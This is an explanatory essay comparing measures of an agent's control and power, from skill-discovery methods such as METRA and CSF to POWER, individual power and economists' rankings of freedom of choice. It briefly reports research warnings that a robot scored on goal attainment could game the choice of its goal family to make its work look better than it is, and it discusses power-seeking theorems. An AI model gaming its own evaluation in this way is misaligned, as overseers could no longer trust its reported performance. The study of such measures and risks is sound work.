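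CSD worked well in a simulated kitchen with 13 tasks, such as opening a microwave or lifting a kettle. Each method learned 16 skills without any information about the tasks. Park and colleagues then ran 50 trajectories with randomly chosen skills and counted the tasks completed at least once. CSD completed about 10 of the 13 on average, compared with 4 for DIAYN, 2 for LSD and none for DADS. One success in 50 attempts is weak evidence of control, but CSD also did best in a stricter test, in which a second controller had to choose skills to complete a specified task.

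In the robot-arm experiments, CSD with the full state did about as well as the best earlier method did when researchers restricted it to features of the object. CSD learned a distinction that people previously had to supply, so it reduces the need for hand-picked features.

CSD's distance has a serious defect as a measure of control, though, because it shrinks as the agent improves. If one agent has just learned to move the kettle and another has done it reliably for weeks, CSD assigns that movement a larger distance for the beginner. The distance is useful for deciding what an agent should practise next, but it can't rank agents by how much they control.

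### METRA: number of steps

The third proposal measures the difference between two states by the smallest number of steps it takes to get from one to the other. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, start from the fact that mutual information is itself a Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares the actual joint distribution of states and skills, p(s, z), with p(s)p(z), the distribution that would hold if the choice of skill had no effect on the state. METRA replaces the divergence with a Wasserstein distance:

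I_W(S; Z) = W(p(s, z), p(s)p(z))

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Mutual information reaches its maximum once the skills' states stop overlapping, but the Wasserstein version keeps growing as those states move farther apart.

Exact calculation would be slow, so METRA simplifies the objective to

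maximise E[Σ (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t))·z], subject to ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for states one step apart

This is LSD's reward with a new constraint. Each step can change φ by at most 1, so φ can't place two states further apart than the number of steps between them.

Measuring distance in steps avoids LSD's problem of units, because the number of steps between two states is the same whether the states are recorded in metres, degrees or pixels. Because φ has only a few dimensions, training uses them for the parts of the state whose extremes are the most steps apart. With two dimensions, φ represented the floor coordinates of both Ant and a humanoid robot, and mostly left out the positions of their legs. Park and colleagues compare this to principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarises data by the directions in which it varies most.

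They tested METRA in five simulated environments against 11 earlier methods, though not every method ran in every environment. In two of them, a four-legged robot and a humanoid had to learn from 64-by-64-pixel camera images. METRA was the only method tested there with which the robots learned to move in many directions.

However, METRA still depends on what the designers make visible. When it learned from images, they had to colour the floor in a gradient so that the agent could tell from a picture where it was. On a plain floor, pictures from two distant places could look the same, and a method that uses only pictures could not give them different values of φ.

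The scoring also suited METRA. In the walking environments, the main score was the number of one-by-one squares of floor (or, for HalfCheetah, stretches of track) that the robot visited, which is close to what METRA maximises. METRA was also best or nearly best on most of the five later tasks that used its skills, but these tasks involved reaching places and jumping hurdles. The results show that METRA finds skills that are good for travelling, but they provide little evidence about skills that matter for reasons unrelated to travel.

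A count of steps also gives odd results when something changes the environment. Suppose two rooms are 40 steps apart, and a builder adds a door that brings them within two steps. The agent now has better control over which room it is in, but METRA treats the rooms as almost the same place. Park and colleagues state that METRA assumes a fixed environment.

Changes that are hard to reverse cause a similar problem. The distance between φ(x) and φ(y) is the same in both directions, so it can't exceed the *smaller* of the two step counts. If an agent can lock a door in one step but needs 500 steps to unlock it, φ puts the locked and unlocked states at most 1 apart. Park and colleagues point out this limitation and suggest a distance that depends on direction. They say the limitation matters little in their benchmarks, where most moves are easy to undo. It is serious for a measure of power, which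 should detect actions like locking people out.

### Using people or language to define the difference

The x-y prior and the hint about the object on the table are crude forms of human guidance. CSD's theorem allows subtler guidance, because d can be any non-negative function, including one that reflects what people consider different.

In language-guided skill discovery, a language model describes states in words, and the distance between two states is how much their descriptions differ in meaning. If the model describes all sixteen poses of the robot as "the robot is standing still", they count as nearly the same. States described as "the door is locked" and "the door is open" can be far apart even though a single step separates them. A user can also prompt the model to describe particular aspects of the scene.

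This addresses importance more directly than distance or difficulty does, but it relies on the user and the language model to judge what matters. It can also miss differences between skills, because a description written from the state is a coarser view of it, and the data-processing inequality applies. For example, if the model describes the furniture in a control room but leaves out the position of a small valve, two skills that differ only in how they set the valve count as the same.

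### The defence of mutual information

*Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) accepts that METRA works well but disputes the lesson drawn in the METRA paper, arguing that mutual information can explain most of METRA's success. MISL stands for mutual information skill learning. Benjamin Eysenbach, the lead author of DIAYN, co-wrote the 2024 paper.

They begin with a difference between METRA's theory and its code. In theory, every pair of neighbouring states must satisfy the constraint. In the code, a single penalty weight covers all pairs, so the constraint only has to hold on average:

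E[‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖²] ≤ 1

After METRA trained on Ant for 20 million steps, the average value per step was 0.9884, with individual values spread around it. Some steps therefore broke the rule that links φ to the number of steps, so METRA's success can't depend on that rule holding exactly.

Next, they show that with the averaged constraint, the training of φ closely approximates a known lower bound on the mutual information between a skill and a pair of successive states. With Δ now standing for the change in a single step, φ(s′) − φ(s), the bound is

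I(S, S′; Z) ≥ E[Δ·z] − E[log E_{z′} exp(Δ·z′)]

The first term measures how well the step agrees with the skill the agent is following. The second subtracts a measure of how well the step agrees with skills z′ drawn at random. When Zheng and colleagues trained φ on this bound instead of METRA's objective, the robot covered just as much ground.

METRA's reward for the policy, however, contains only the first term of the bound. Suppose the skill space has two dimensions and a step goes exactly in the skill's direction. A step of length 1 earns 1 from the first term alone and 0.76 from the full bound. A step of length 10 earns 10 from the first term alone but only 2.06 from the full bound. The full bound therefore gives the policy much less incentive to move far.

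Zheng and colleagues confirmed that this matters. When they rewarded their own method with the full bound, it failed to discover skills. They describe the shorter reward as a lower bound on a different quantity, an *information bottleneck*:

I(S, S′; Z) − I(S, S′; φ(S′) − φ(S))

Maximising this quantity favours changes in φ that reveal the skill and carry little other information about the step. The paper concludes that maximising mutual information alone may not be enough to produce diverse skills. It thereby concedes much of what Park and his co-authors had been arguing since 2022, but explains it differently.

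The new method, contrastive successor features (CSF), trains φ on the bound, with extra weight on the second term, and rewards the policy with the first term. Zheng and colleagues compared it with METRA in six environments, with ten runs of each. In four of them, CSF covered about as much ground or completed about as many tasks as METRA. It did much better in Robobin, which uses a robot arm, and worse on the four-legged robot with camera images. When the agents had to reach specified goals, CSF was somewhat behind in three environments and ahead in Ant.

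It's fair to call this a draw, with some caveats. The two methods' skill spaces sometimes differed in size. For the humanoid, CSF's had eight dimensions and METRA's had two. CSF also depends heavily on the exact form of the comparison between Δ and z, since the other forms Zheng and colleagues tried performed very badly.

By the end of 2024, the two sides largely agreed on rewarding the agent for moving consistently in one direction of a learned space and on stopping the space from stretching. They disagreed about the theory behind this. People would most want a measure of power in environments with more objects, partial views and more randomness, but Zheng and colleagues considered it unclear whether CSF would scale to them.

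The reply justifies mutual information as a way to train φ, but not the skill count as a measure. The count only makes sense when the average reward estimates mutual information, and the rewards that led to wide-ranging skills in METRA and CSF don't estimate it.

### Getting a count back, and what it would mean

An observer could still get a count from any of these distances by choosing a minimum separation ε and counting how many results the agent can reliably produce that are all at least ε apart. If the distance is in metres across the floor and ε is one metre, a robot that only changes its pose has a count of 1. A robot that can run ten metres in any direction can reach 62 such points around the edge of its range, and one that can run twenty metres can reach 125. Economists have proposed related diversity measures for sets of options.

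This version of the count deals with static skills, but the observer must also choose the distance and ε, as well as O. If the distance includes joint angles and ε is small enough, all the poses count again. Suppose an agent can flip ten lamps, one per step. If ε is two steps, patterns must differ by at least two flips to count separately, so at most 512 of the 1,024 patterns can count.

A distance can be worth this trouble if it reflects something people care about. Travelling far and moving awkward objects matter for many tasks, which is why LSD, CSD and METRA outperformed DIAYN on many of them. But people designed those tasks, and they naturally chose ones like crossing a floor and opening a microwave. The results show that distance and difficulty are good guides to what is useful for a robot in a nearly empty simulated world.

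The distances used by LSD, CSD and METRA are poor guides to power. An agent can travel a long way across an empty desert without affecting anyone. Balancing a pencil on its tip is hard and changes very little. Flipping all ten lamps takes more steps than switching off the one that marks a harbour entrance, but the harbour lamp is the one that matters to ships. Powerful agents can often do important things easily. A head of state can dismiss a minister with a signature, and an administrator can delete a company's accounts with one command. These actions take few steps, move almost nothing and may be ones the person has done many times before, so LSD, CSD and METRA could all rate them as small changes.

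## The case for measuring attainable goals instead of distinguishable behaviours

A head of state who can remove a minister at will has the same power whether the removal takes one signature or a hundred. Many people would describe power this way, as the ability to get what one might want. A measure built on that idea starts from a set of possible goals and combines the agent's chances of reaching each one. The number of distinguishable things the agent can do then affects the measure only as far as it helps the agent reach those goals.

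Counting a person's successes isn't enough to measure their power to get what they might want, because their goals may change and an observer may not know what they are. Two measures of this power, POWER and individual power, therefore cover many goals, most of which the agent doesn't have.

### POWER averages over reward functions

Alexander Turner and colleagues defined POWER, in capitals, in their 2021 paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They represent each thing an agent might want as a reward function R. The optimal value V*_R(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from state s onward if it follows the best policy for R. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards at each step. POWER averages the optimal value over a distribution D of reward functions:

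POWER_D(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E_{R∼D}[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total into an average reward per step. To estimate POWER, a program would draw a reward function from D, find the best policy for it, record the rescaled value, and repeat this many times.

The best policy changes with each reward drawn, so POWER reflects what the agent could do for any of these rewards. It also assumes the agent always finds the best policy, so an agent that has learned nothing has the same POWER as a skilled one with the same body in the same state. Their skill counts could be very different.

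### Individual power counts goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use goals that are either reached or not. A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which a person is at home. Heitzig and Potham want robots to preserve people's power without guessing what each person wants, so their measure covers a wide family of goals:

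I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ

C_g(s) is the attainment of goal g, the person's chance of reaching it if they tried, and ζ is an exponent greater than 1. If the person can reach any one of k goals for sure, each of those terms is 1 and individual power is log₂ k, so eight such goals give 3 bits. Raising 2 to this value therefore gives an effective number of attainable goals, much as the skill count is an effective number of distinguishable skills.

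Attainment depends on a model of how the person would actually behave, including their mistakes, so extra options can be harmful. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), a revised version of the theory, describes a robot that decides how many options to put on a menu for a person who sometimes picks one they didn't want. Suppose they pick the right one out of k with probability e³/(e³ + k − 1), and ζ = 2. Individual power is 1.8 bits with 5 options, peaks at 2.4 bits with 19, and falls to 1.5 bits with 100. Empowerment keeps rising, from 2.3 bits to 4.2 and then 6.6, because it doesn't account for the person's mistakes.

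In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham chose an exponent above 1 to give a robot a reason to reduce uncertainty. They took the logarithm so that power would be measured in bits, and called that choice "somewhat arbitrary". The 2026 revision derives the formula from axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable measure should meet:

| Axioms | What they imply |
|---|---|
| The names of goals don't matter. Raising any attainment raises power. A goal with equal attainment in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher. Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. | Power depends on a sum with one term per goal. |
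| Moving some attainment from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power. | Each term grows faster as attainment rises. |
| Multiplying every attainment by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of situations. | Each term is C^ζ, with ζ > 1. |
| If a person faces two unrelated situations at once, their powers add up. | The measure is the logarithm of the sum. |

The exponent ζ sets how strongly the measure favours reliability. If a person can reach either of two goals for sure, the sum is 2. If they have a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals, the sum is also 2 when ζ = 1, but only 1 when ζ = 2.

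Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetric around zero. A person who can choose any of k outcomes for sure has log₂ k bits of individual power. If each outcome has probability 1/k whatever the person does, individual power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, or −log₂ k when ζ = 2. Heitzig and Potham interpret this as nature having all the power. If one outcome is certain whatever the person does, individual power is zero.

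Heitzig and Potham use less restrictive axioms for attainment, which allow many formulas, and pick the simplest, the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. With a discount factor of 0.95, a goal that the person will certainly reach in ten steps has an attainment of about 0.6.

### Why attainment guarantees information

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to the information measures. Suppose a person has one of N equally likely goals, and no trajectory can satisfy two of them. Write G for the goal, A for the person's actions and ξ for the resulting trajectory. Then

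B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ empowerment

B is a minimum calculated from individual power. I(G; ξ), goal revelation, is the information the trajectory gives about the goal. I(A → ξ) is the information the person's actions contribute to the trajectory.

To see why B is a minimum, imagine an observer who watches the trajectory and guesses whichever goal came true. The guess is right every time the person succeeds. An observer can't be right that often without information about the goal, and a standard result called Fano's inequality gives the least amount needed:

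B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^I(s) / N

Here h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. With ζ = 1 and no discounting, e is the average failure rate. For four goals, B is 2 bits if the person always succeeds, 1.37 bits if they succeed 90% of the time and 0.21 bits if they succeed 50% of the time. B is zero at 25%, the success rate of blind guessing, and at any lower rate. A larger exponent ζ raises e and so gives a weaker guarantee. At a 90% success rate, ζ = 2 lowers B to about 1 bit.

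The middle inequality holds because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the trajectory can't carry more information about the goal than the actions put into it. Ordinary mutual information between actions and trajectory would overstate what the actions contribute, because people react to what they see and their actions can therefore match events they didn't influence. I(A → ξ) is instead *directed* information, which sums over every step the information that the actions so far provide about the next state beyond what earlier states already provide. It exceeds goal revelation when the person's behaviour varies for reasons unrelated to the goal. The two are equal if the person's goal and what they have seen fully determine each action.

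Empowerment comes last because it is the maximum directed information that any way of choosing actions could generate, including the way the person actually chooses.

People who nearly always reach mutually exclusive goals must produce different trajectories for different goals, so high attainment guarantees that trajectories carry information about the goals. Informative trajectories don't guarantee attainment, though, because a miswired control panel can produce a different wrong result for each goal. An observer could then infer what the person wanted from the trajectory, although the person never gets it. High empowerment doesn't guarantee information about the goals either, because an environment can offer a great deal of influence over things that serve none of them. Pursuing four goals uses at most 2 bits, so if empowerment is 10 bits, at least 8 of them do nothing to tell the goals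 apart.

The paper by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues is a preprint, and they report that a language model carried out the derivations. But the proof of the chain is short, and each step uses a standard result.

Individual power itself can exceed empowerment, so it doesn't share B's place in the chain. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment in a one-step problem where every outcome is a goal, ζ = 1 and the person acts optimally. For example, if a person can aim at either of two outcomes and hits the chosen one 80% of the time, individual power is log₂ 1.6, or 0.68 bits, while B, goal revelation and empowerment are all 0.28 bits.

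Real goals often overlap. For example, one evening out can provide both a meal and a conversation. For overlapping goals, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove another minimum, which depends on P, how often people satisfy the goal they are pursuing, and q, the share of all goals that an average trajectory satisfies.

I(G; ξ) ≥ P log₂(P / q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P) / (1 − q))

If people succeed 90% of the time and an average trajectory satisfies three goals out of ten, the trajectory carries at least 1.15 bits of information about the goal. If one outcome satisfies all ten goals, the trajectory may carry no information about the goal, because a person can succeed every time with the same behaviour.

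### Neutral goals bring the count back

The measure depends on which goals are in the family. Including everything the agent could bring about would avoid having to choose, but it would turn the measure back into a count.

Suppose the world is deterministic and the agent can go to any of n end states, where it will stay. Make every end state a goal and ignore discounting. Each attainment is 1, and 1 raised to any exponent is still 1, so

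I(s) = log₂(1 + 1 + … + 1) = log₂ n

Empowerment is also log₂ n. With enough labels, and a discriminator that sees the final state, the maximum skill count is n.

For POWER, the equivalent neutral choice is to give each end state an independent reward, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The agent goes to the best one. The best reward is below x only if all n rewards are, which has probability xⁿ. The expected best reward is therefore

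∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n / (n + 1)

This is 0.5 for one end state, 0.67 for two, 0.91 for ten and 0.999 for a thousand. The scale differs from that of individual power, but the ranking is the same, because both depend only on n. If every pattern is a goal, an agent that can set the ten lamps to any of 1,024 patterns has an individual power of 10 bits, whether or not anyone cares about the lamps.

If the family contains only two goals, "all the lamps are off" and "at least one lamp is on", individual power drops to 1 bit. The maximum skill count would likewise drop to 2 if the discriminator received only whether any lamp was on. In a deterministic world, when the goals divide the end states into groups, choosing the goals is the same decision as choosing the observed features O. Goals still have an advantage, because it is easier to argue about whether someone might want a result than about whether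 a discriminator should receive it as input.

POWER and the counts can rank agents differently once chance is involved. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an agent may choose among 1,000 end states or must go to one particular place. With independent uniform rewards, its average best reward is halfway between 0.999 and 0.5, or just under 0.75. A second agent that can always choose among three end states gets exactly 0.75, so POWER ranks it very slightly higher. Individual power with ζ = 2 ranks the first agent higher, at 8 bits to 1.6, and so does empowerment, at 5 bits to 1.6. POWER rises only from 0.75 to 0.999 between three options and a thousand, so the risk of having just one lowers an agent's ranking much more under POWER than under the other two measures.

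### The dispute over reward priors

D is a prior over rewards, which assigns a probability to each reward function before anyone knows what the agent wants. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026), which concerns an AI that can only give advice, requires a measure of power to work without a prior. Oberman calls the prior the known weak point of power-seeking theorems, which show that the best policies for most rewards lead to states with more options. The paper credits this criticism to David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney.

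The prior over rewards can change which agent has more POWER. Suppose one agent can reach three rooms and another can reach two different rooms. If each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, their POWER is 0.75 and 0.67. But independence is not a neutral assumption, because it treats two waiting rooms as no more alike than a hospital and a beach. If the first agent's rooms are identical waiting rooms, it is more sensible to give all three the same reward in every draw. Its POWER is then 0.5, and the second agent ranks higher.

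Individual power relies on a similar assumption. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that it needs no belief about which goal a person has. But its sum gives every goal the same weight. With ζ = 1, lasting end states and optimal behaviour, 2^I(s)/N is the average attainment over the N goals. This equals the POWER of the state if, under D, one goal is chosen uniformly at random and reaching it gives a reward of 1. The objection to priors therefore applies to both measures.

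One reply is that Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for more than one prior. They start from any distribution of rewards and consider every way of reassigning the rewards among the states. If one starting point's options include a copy of another's, at least as many of these reassignments favour the first as favour the second. The rewards therefore need not be independent or uniform. Critics can still answer that giving equal weight to every reassignment treats all states alike, which is the assumption they dispute.

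Oberman compares states without a prior, counting one state as at least as powerful as another if the agent could do at least as well from it under every possible utility function. Taken literally, this can't rank any two different states. If one person cares only about being in the kitchen and another only about being in the hall, each does best by starting in their preferred room. Oberman's theorems avoid this problem because they compare the same state under different amounts of influence from the adviser. To compare different states, we would have to leave out the starting moment, as POWER does when it subtracts R(s).

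With that change, an agent that can reach rooms 1, 2 and 3 ranks above one that can reach only rooms 1 and 2, regardless of what anyone wants. But the two agents can't be ranked if the second can instead reach only rooms 4 and 5. Oberman accepts such gaps, and gives the example of a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere, since each has an advantage the other lacks.

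Some questions about power can be settled without an answer for such pairs. Oberman proves that as a larger share of a person's behaviour follows an adviser's recommendations, the value they can guarantee themselves never rises. This holds for any utility function, so it doesn't require a judgement about which goals are likely or important. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone, and that the person ignores the advice entirely when they don't follow it.

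When the prior-free comparison gives no answer, someone has to supply weights. Oberman uses only the utility function the person had at the start, which is reasonable when the person's aims are known. This doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know how much an agent with unknown goals could achieve, and a prior seems hard to avoid in that case. The evaluator can at least repeat the calculation with several priors and report which rankings stay the same.

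### Luck can look like control

Oberman's other complaint is that POWER combines an agent's ability to steer with its luck. An agent with one possible end state has no choice, but the formula n/(n + 1) still gives it 0.5. With other priors, this error can change how agents rank. Suppose a prisoner can only stay in a comfortable cell, whose reward is uniform between 0.8 and 1, while a free agent can choose between two places with rewards uniform between 0 and 1. The prisoner then has a higher POWER (0.9) than the free agent (0.67).

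We can correct this example by subtracting the reward each agent would expect from choosing at random. The prisoner then scores zero and the free agent about 0.17. But random choice isn't the only possible baseline. Oberman measures the adviser's power by how far it can move events from what would happen if the person followed their default policy.

Individual power has its own problem with luck, which comes from the preference for reliability. Suppose a drinks machine gives one person tea 90% of the time and coffee 10% of the time, whichever button they press. Another machine gives a different person the drink they choose 60% of the time and the other drink 40% of the time. Only the second person has any influence over the result. With ζ = 2, however, the sums are

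- first person: 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82
- second person: 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72

so the person with no influence ranks higher. With ζ = 1 the sums are 1 and 1.2, which gives the right order, but the reliability axiom rules out that exponent. Empowerment handles this case correctly, since it is zero for the first person and slightly positive for the second. An evaluator who uses individual power should therefore also check how much the attainments depend on what the person does.

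### Choosing the goals can decide the result

People can also manipulate a goal family. Suppose Ana can only go to a concert, while Ben can choose among four careers. If the family consists of the concert and the four careers, Ana has 0 bits and Ben has 2. If someone replaces the concert with a separate goal for each of its 200 seats, and Ana can choose any seat, she has 7.6 bits, even though neither person's life has changed.

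Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a family of goals may divide some goals into many more variations than others, and that a robot could end up with a "convenient" set of goals that makes its work look better than it is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise warn that a robot rewarded for attainment could game the choice of its own goal family. Adding goals that people already reach would be easier for such a robot than helping them reach new ones.

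Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the goals from what language models have learned about people in general. This would avoid collecting data on each individual and make it harder for one designer to pick a convenient list. But the result would depend on how the model divides up human goals, and the model might describe concerts in far more detail than careers.

An appendix to the 2026 revision proposes removing the choice of goals by making every possible state a goal. When the possible futures branch like a tree, a simple recursion gives an individual's power. In a deterministic world with a discount factor close to 1, this power is the logarithm of the number of states in the tree. The proposal therefore prevents manipulation by going back to counting. For example, a person who makes three two-way choices in a row has a tree of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 states, which gives a power of log₂ 15,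 or about 3.9 bits.

The number of states depends on how much detail the model includes. Suppose a modeller splits each of the eight final states in two, according to whether a window is open. If the person can choose whether it is open, there are 23 states and individual power rises to 4.5 bits. If chance decides, the person has only a 50% chance of getting each final state they might want. With ζ = 2, the sum is 7 + 16 × 0.25 = 11, and individual power falls to 3.5 bits. A skill count would at least ignore the window in this second case, since the person doesn't influence it. Heitzig and Potham themselves rejected single-state goals in 2025, partly because such a family of goals works poorly when someone refines the model of the world.

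A more modest safeguard is to fix the family of goals before measuring, use the same family for every agent in the comparison, and keep the system being scored from controlling it. This prevents anyone from adding 200 seats after seeing the results. It can't show that the original list was good, and every goal still has equal weight, so seeing a concert counts as much as having a career unless someone lists the career more than once.

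## The case for weighing options by their importance

Giving a concert the same weight as a career seems wrong to many people. Economists and philosophers who study freedom of choice describe a person's situation as an opportunity set, or menu, from which the person can pick one option. They have argued for decades about whether anyone can rank menus by the freedom they offer without judging the options themselves.

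Standard economics values a menu by its best option, because that is the one the person will take. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected in his lecture *Freedom of Choice* (1987) that if a person lost every option but the best, this approach would count them as exactly as well off as before.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer. On the standard view, a society that offers her only engineering is as good for her as one where she chooses it from a wide range of jobs. Anyone who thinks Jill loses something in the first society needs a way to value the jobs she would turn down, and the simplest way is to count them.

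### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking menus:

1. **Anonymity.** All menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
2. **Strict monotonicity.** A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing an option they share, doesn't change how they rank.

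They proved that only one ranking satisfies all three, and it ranks menus by their number of options. They called this principle "naive" themselves.

The proof starts from anonymity, which implies that {a} and {c} offer equal freedom. Adding b to both preserves this, so {a, b} and {b, c} offer equal freedom. Likewise, {b} and {d} offer equal freedom, so adding c to both gives equal freedom for {b, c} and {c, d}. Therefore {a, b} and {c, d} offer equal freedom, and repeating these steps extends the result to any two menus of the same size.

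Strict monotonicity ranks {a, b} above {a}. Adding c to both menus preserves the ranking, so {a, b, c} ranks above {a, c}. The same reasoning extends to larger menus, so an extra option always adds freedom. Suppose menu A has more options than menu B. If we remove options from A until the sizes match, the shortened menu ranks equally with B. The full menu A ranks above the shortened one, so it also ranks above B.

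Foster weakened the axioms to find out which one contributes most to the result. If the axioms allow an extra option to add nothing, the only possible ranking besides counting options is one in which all menus are equal. If, in addition, independence applies only to adding options and not to removing them, menus can also be ranked by counting options up to some limit. With a limit of three, for example, a menu of three options ranks equal to a menu of 300.

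None of these rankings depends on what the options are. Foster concludes that anonymity is the main reason. Anonymity is a natural assumption if we know nothing about the options, but it is hard to defend once we know which ones the person prefers.

### When a new option nearly duplicates an old one

Counting also goes wrong when options are similar, in this case because of independence. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, consider someone who has to make a trip. A menu with only a blue car may offer this person as much freedom as a menu with only a train. If we add a red car to both menus, independence requires {blue car, red car} to offer as much freedom as {train, red car}, but most people would say that the second menu offers more.

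This example violates the adding half of independence, which Foster regards as fundamental to the idea of freedom. What a red car adds depends on whether the person already has a blue one. If colour makes no difference, strict monotonicity fails too, because the second car adds nothing. Bervoets and Gravel quote Thomas Aquinas on a similar point about value: an angel is worth more than a stone, but two angels aren't necessarily worth more than an angel and a stone.

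### Sen and Taylor: some options matter more

Sen objects that counting options ignores their quality. In an example Foster adapts from Sen's work, one menu has three options called "great", "terrific" and "wonderful", and another has three called "bad", "awful" and "dismal". By counting, the two menus offer equal freedom. Sen instead looks at capabilities, which Foster describes as people's real freedoms to achieve what they "value and have reason to value". A long list of options that nobody has any reason to value would do little for a person's freedom in this sense.

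The philosopher Charles Taylor made a related argument about restrictions in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (2012, first published in 1979). The essay discusses theories that define freedom as the absence of interference by other people. These theories seem to need no judgement about what matters, since an observer could count the interferences.

Taylor tests this idea by comparing Britain with communist Albania. Albania had banned religion, but it probably had fewer traffic lights per person. Most Londoners have to stop at traffic lights every day, while only some of them practise a religion in public. A count of restricted acts could therefore make Albania the freer country. Taylor finds this absurd because religion matters far more to people than crossing a junction without stopping. He argues that we can't compare restrictions without some view of which purposes are significant.

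### Carter and Kramer: what the neutral side can reply

Ian Carter gave the most developed reply in his 1999 book *A Measure of Freedom*. He distinguishes a person's overall freedom from the value of particular freedoms. Taylor's example shows that freedom of religion is worth more than freedom from traffic lights, but it doesn't show that importance is part of the *amount* of freedom, just as gold's higher value doesn't make a kilogram of it heavier than a kilogram of lead.

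Sen's lecture offers some support for this distinction. It separates how much freedom a person has from how important that freedom is to the person's well-being, and both from the role of freedom in judging what is good for society.

Carter also argues that freedom has value beyond the value of the specific things it allows. People don't know what they will want later, or which untried option will turn out well, so they have a reason to want more options in general. If a measure of freedom includes the value of the options, we can't use it to find out whether more freedom makes people's lives better, because part of the answer is already built into the measure.

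A neutral count still needs units, since a walk to the shop could count as one action or a thousand steps. Carter addresses this by treating actions as physical events that take up space and time, and measuring how much physical movement is open to a person. He considers which combinations of actions are possible, because two actions that are each available may not be available together.

Taylor's arithmetic is weaker if we count combinations of choices. Suppose someone has ten independent yes-or-no choices to make in a year, giving 1,024 combinations. A ban that settles one choice removes 512 combinations, while a rule that only stops two choices from both being "yes" removes 256. A traffic light delays a driver but leaves most plans for the year possible, whereas a ban on religion rules out every plan that includes worship.

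However, the physical amount of a restriction may not match its importance. Silent prayer involves almost no movement. If a government could prevent it and nothing else, a physical measure would record a tiny loss of freedom, though believers might consider it the worst restriction of all.

Matthew Kramer takes a middle position in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003). He agrees with Carter that overall freedom is a real quantity and that the physical extent of people's options contributes to it. But he thinks a measure must also give more weight to more important options. Under his measure, the loss of silent prayer would count as serious. The drawback is that two observers could agree on everything a person is able to do and still disagree about how free that person is, because they differ on which options are important.

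Carter's distinction is a good defence of counting as a measure of the *extent* of freedom. It doesn't help to measure power over outcomes that matter, because that requires judging which outcomes are important. On Carter's account, measuring that power would require a second measure alongside the count.

### Measuring the variety of options

Several economists have tried to improve on counting options without directly judging how good each one is. One approach is to measure how different the options are. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) compares sets of options by their range and also considers how to settle conflicts between range and number. For example, three hotels that charge 50, 55 and 60 euros a night outnumber two that charge 30 and 200, but the two cover a wider range of prices.

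Pattanaik and Xu later suggested sorting similar options into groups and counting the groups. The two cars then form one group, while the train and the red car form two. As Bervoets and Gravel point out, the weakness of this method is that it treats any two options as either similar or not, with no degrees of similarity.

Bervoets and Gravel require only that an observer can say which of two pairs of options is more dissimilar. They use three axioms to derive a rule that ranks menus by their most dissimilar pair. If going on foot and taking a train are the most dissimilar ways to travel, {foot, train} ranks above {bike, car, train}, which seems reasonable. But it also ties with {bike, car, foot, train}, which Bervoets and Gravel admit is counterintuitive. They suggest breaking ties by comparing the second most dissimilar pair, then the third, and so on.

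Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe instead list the attributes that options can have, give each attribute a value, and add up the values of all the attributes on the menu. An attribute counts once, however many options share it. Suppose "car" and "train" are worth 5 each and each colour is worth 1. The two cars then score 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, while the train and the red car score 5 + 5 + 1 = 11. This gives the intuitive answer, but only because someone decided that colour is worth less than the type of vehicle.

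Martin van Hees has shown that there are further difficulties, since several reasonable-looking conditions on how diversity should affect freedom contradict one another.

Biologists often measure the diversity of an ecosystem by entropy, which is also the basis of mutual information. Bervoets and Gravel note that, by this measure, a world divided equally between two species of fly is as diverse as one divided equally between chimpanzees and hippopotamuses. A skill count also ignores how different the skills are, which is why distance-based methods of skill discovery reward an agent for larger differences.

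### Counting only the options that add something

Another approach counts an option only if losing it would reduce the person's freedom. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call such options essential. To compare two menus, they combine the menus, find the essential options in the combined menu, and count how many of these each original menu contains. If every option is always essential, this is the same as counting all the options in each menu.

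The rule can produce rankings that go in a circle. Suppose a car makes three bus routes pointless, but neither the car nor the buses affect the value of two boats. The comparisons then go as follows:

- Three bus routes beat two boats, because all five options are essential and three is more than two.
- Two boats beat one car, because all three options are essential and two is more than one.
- One car beats three bus routes, because only the car is essential once it is available.

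Puppe and Xu prove that their rule avoids such circles only under very restrictive conditions. The rule also ignores how similar the essential options are and doesn't specify what makes an option essential. It takes as given which losses reduce freedom, which is a large part of what a measure of freedom is supposed to determine.

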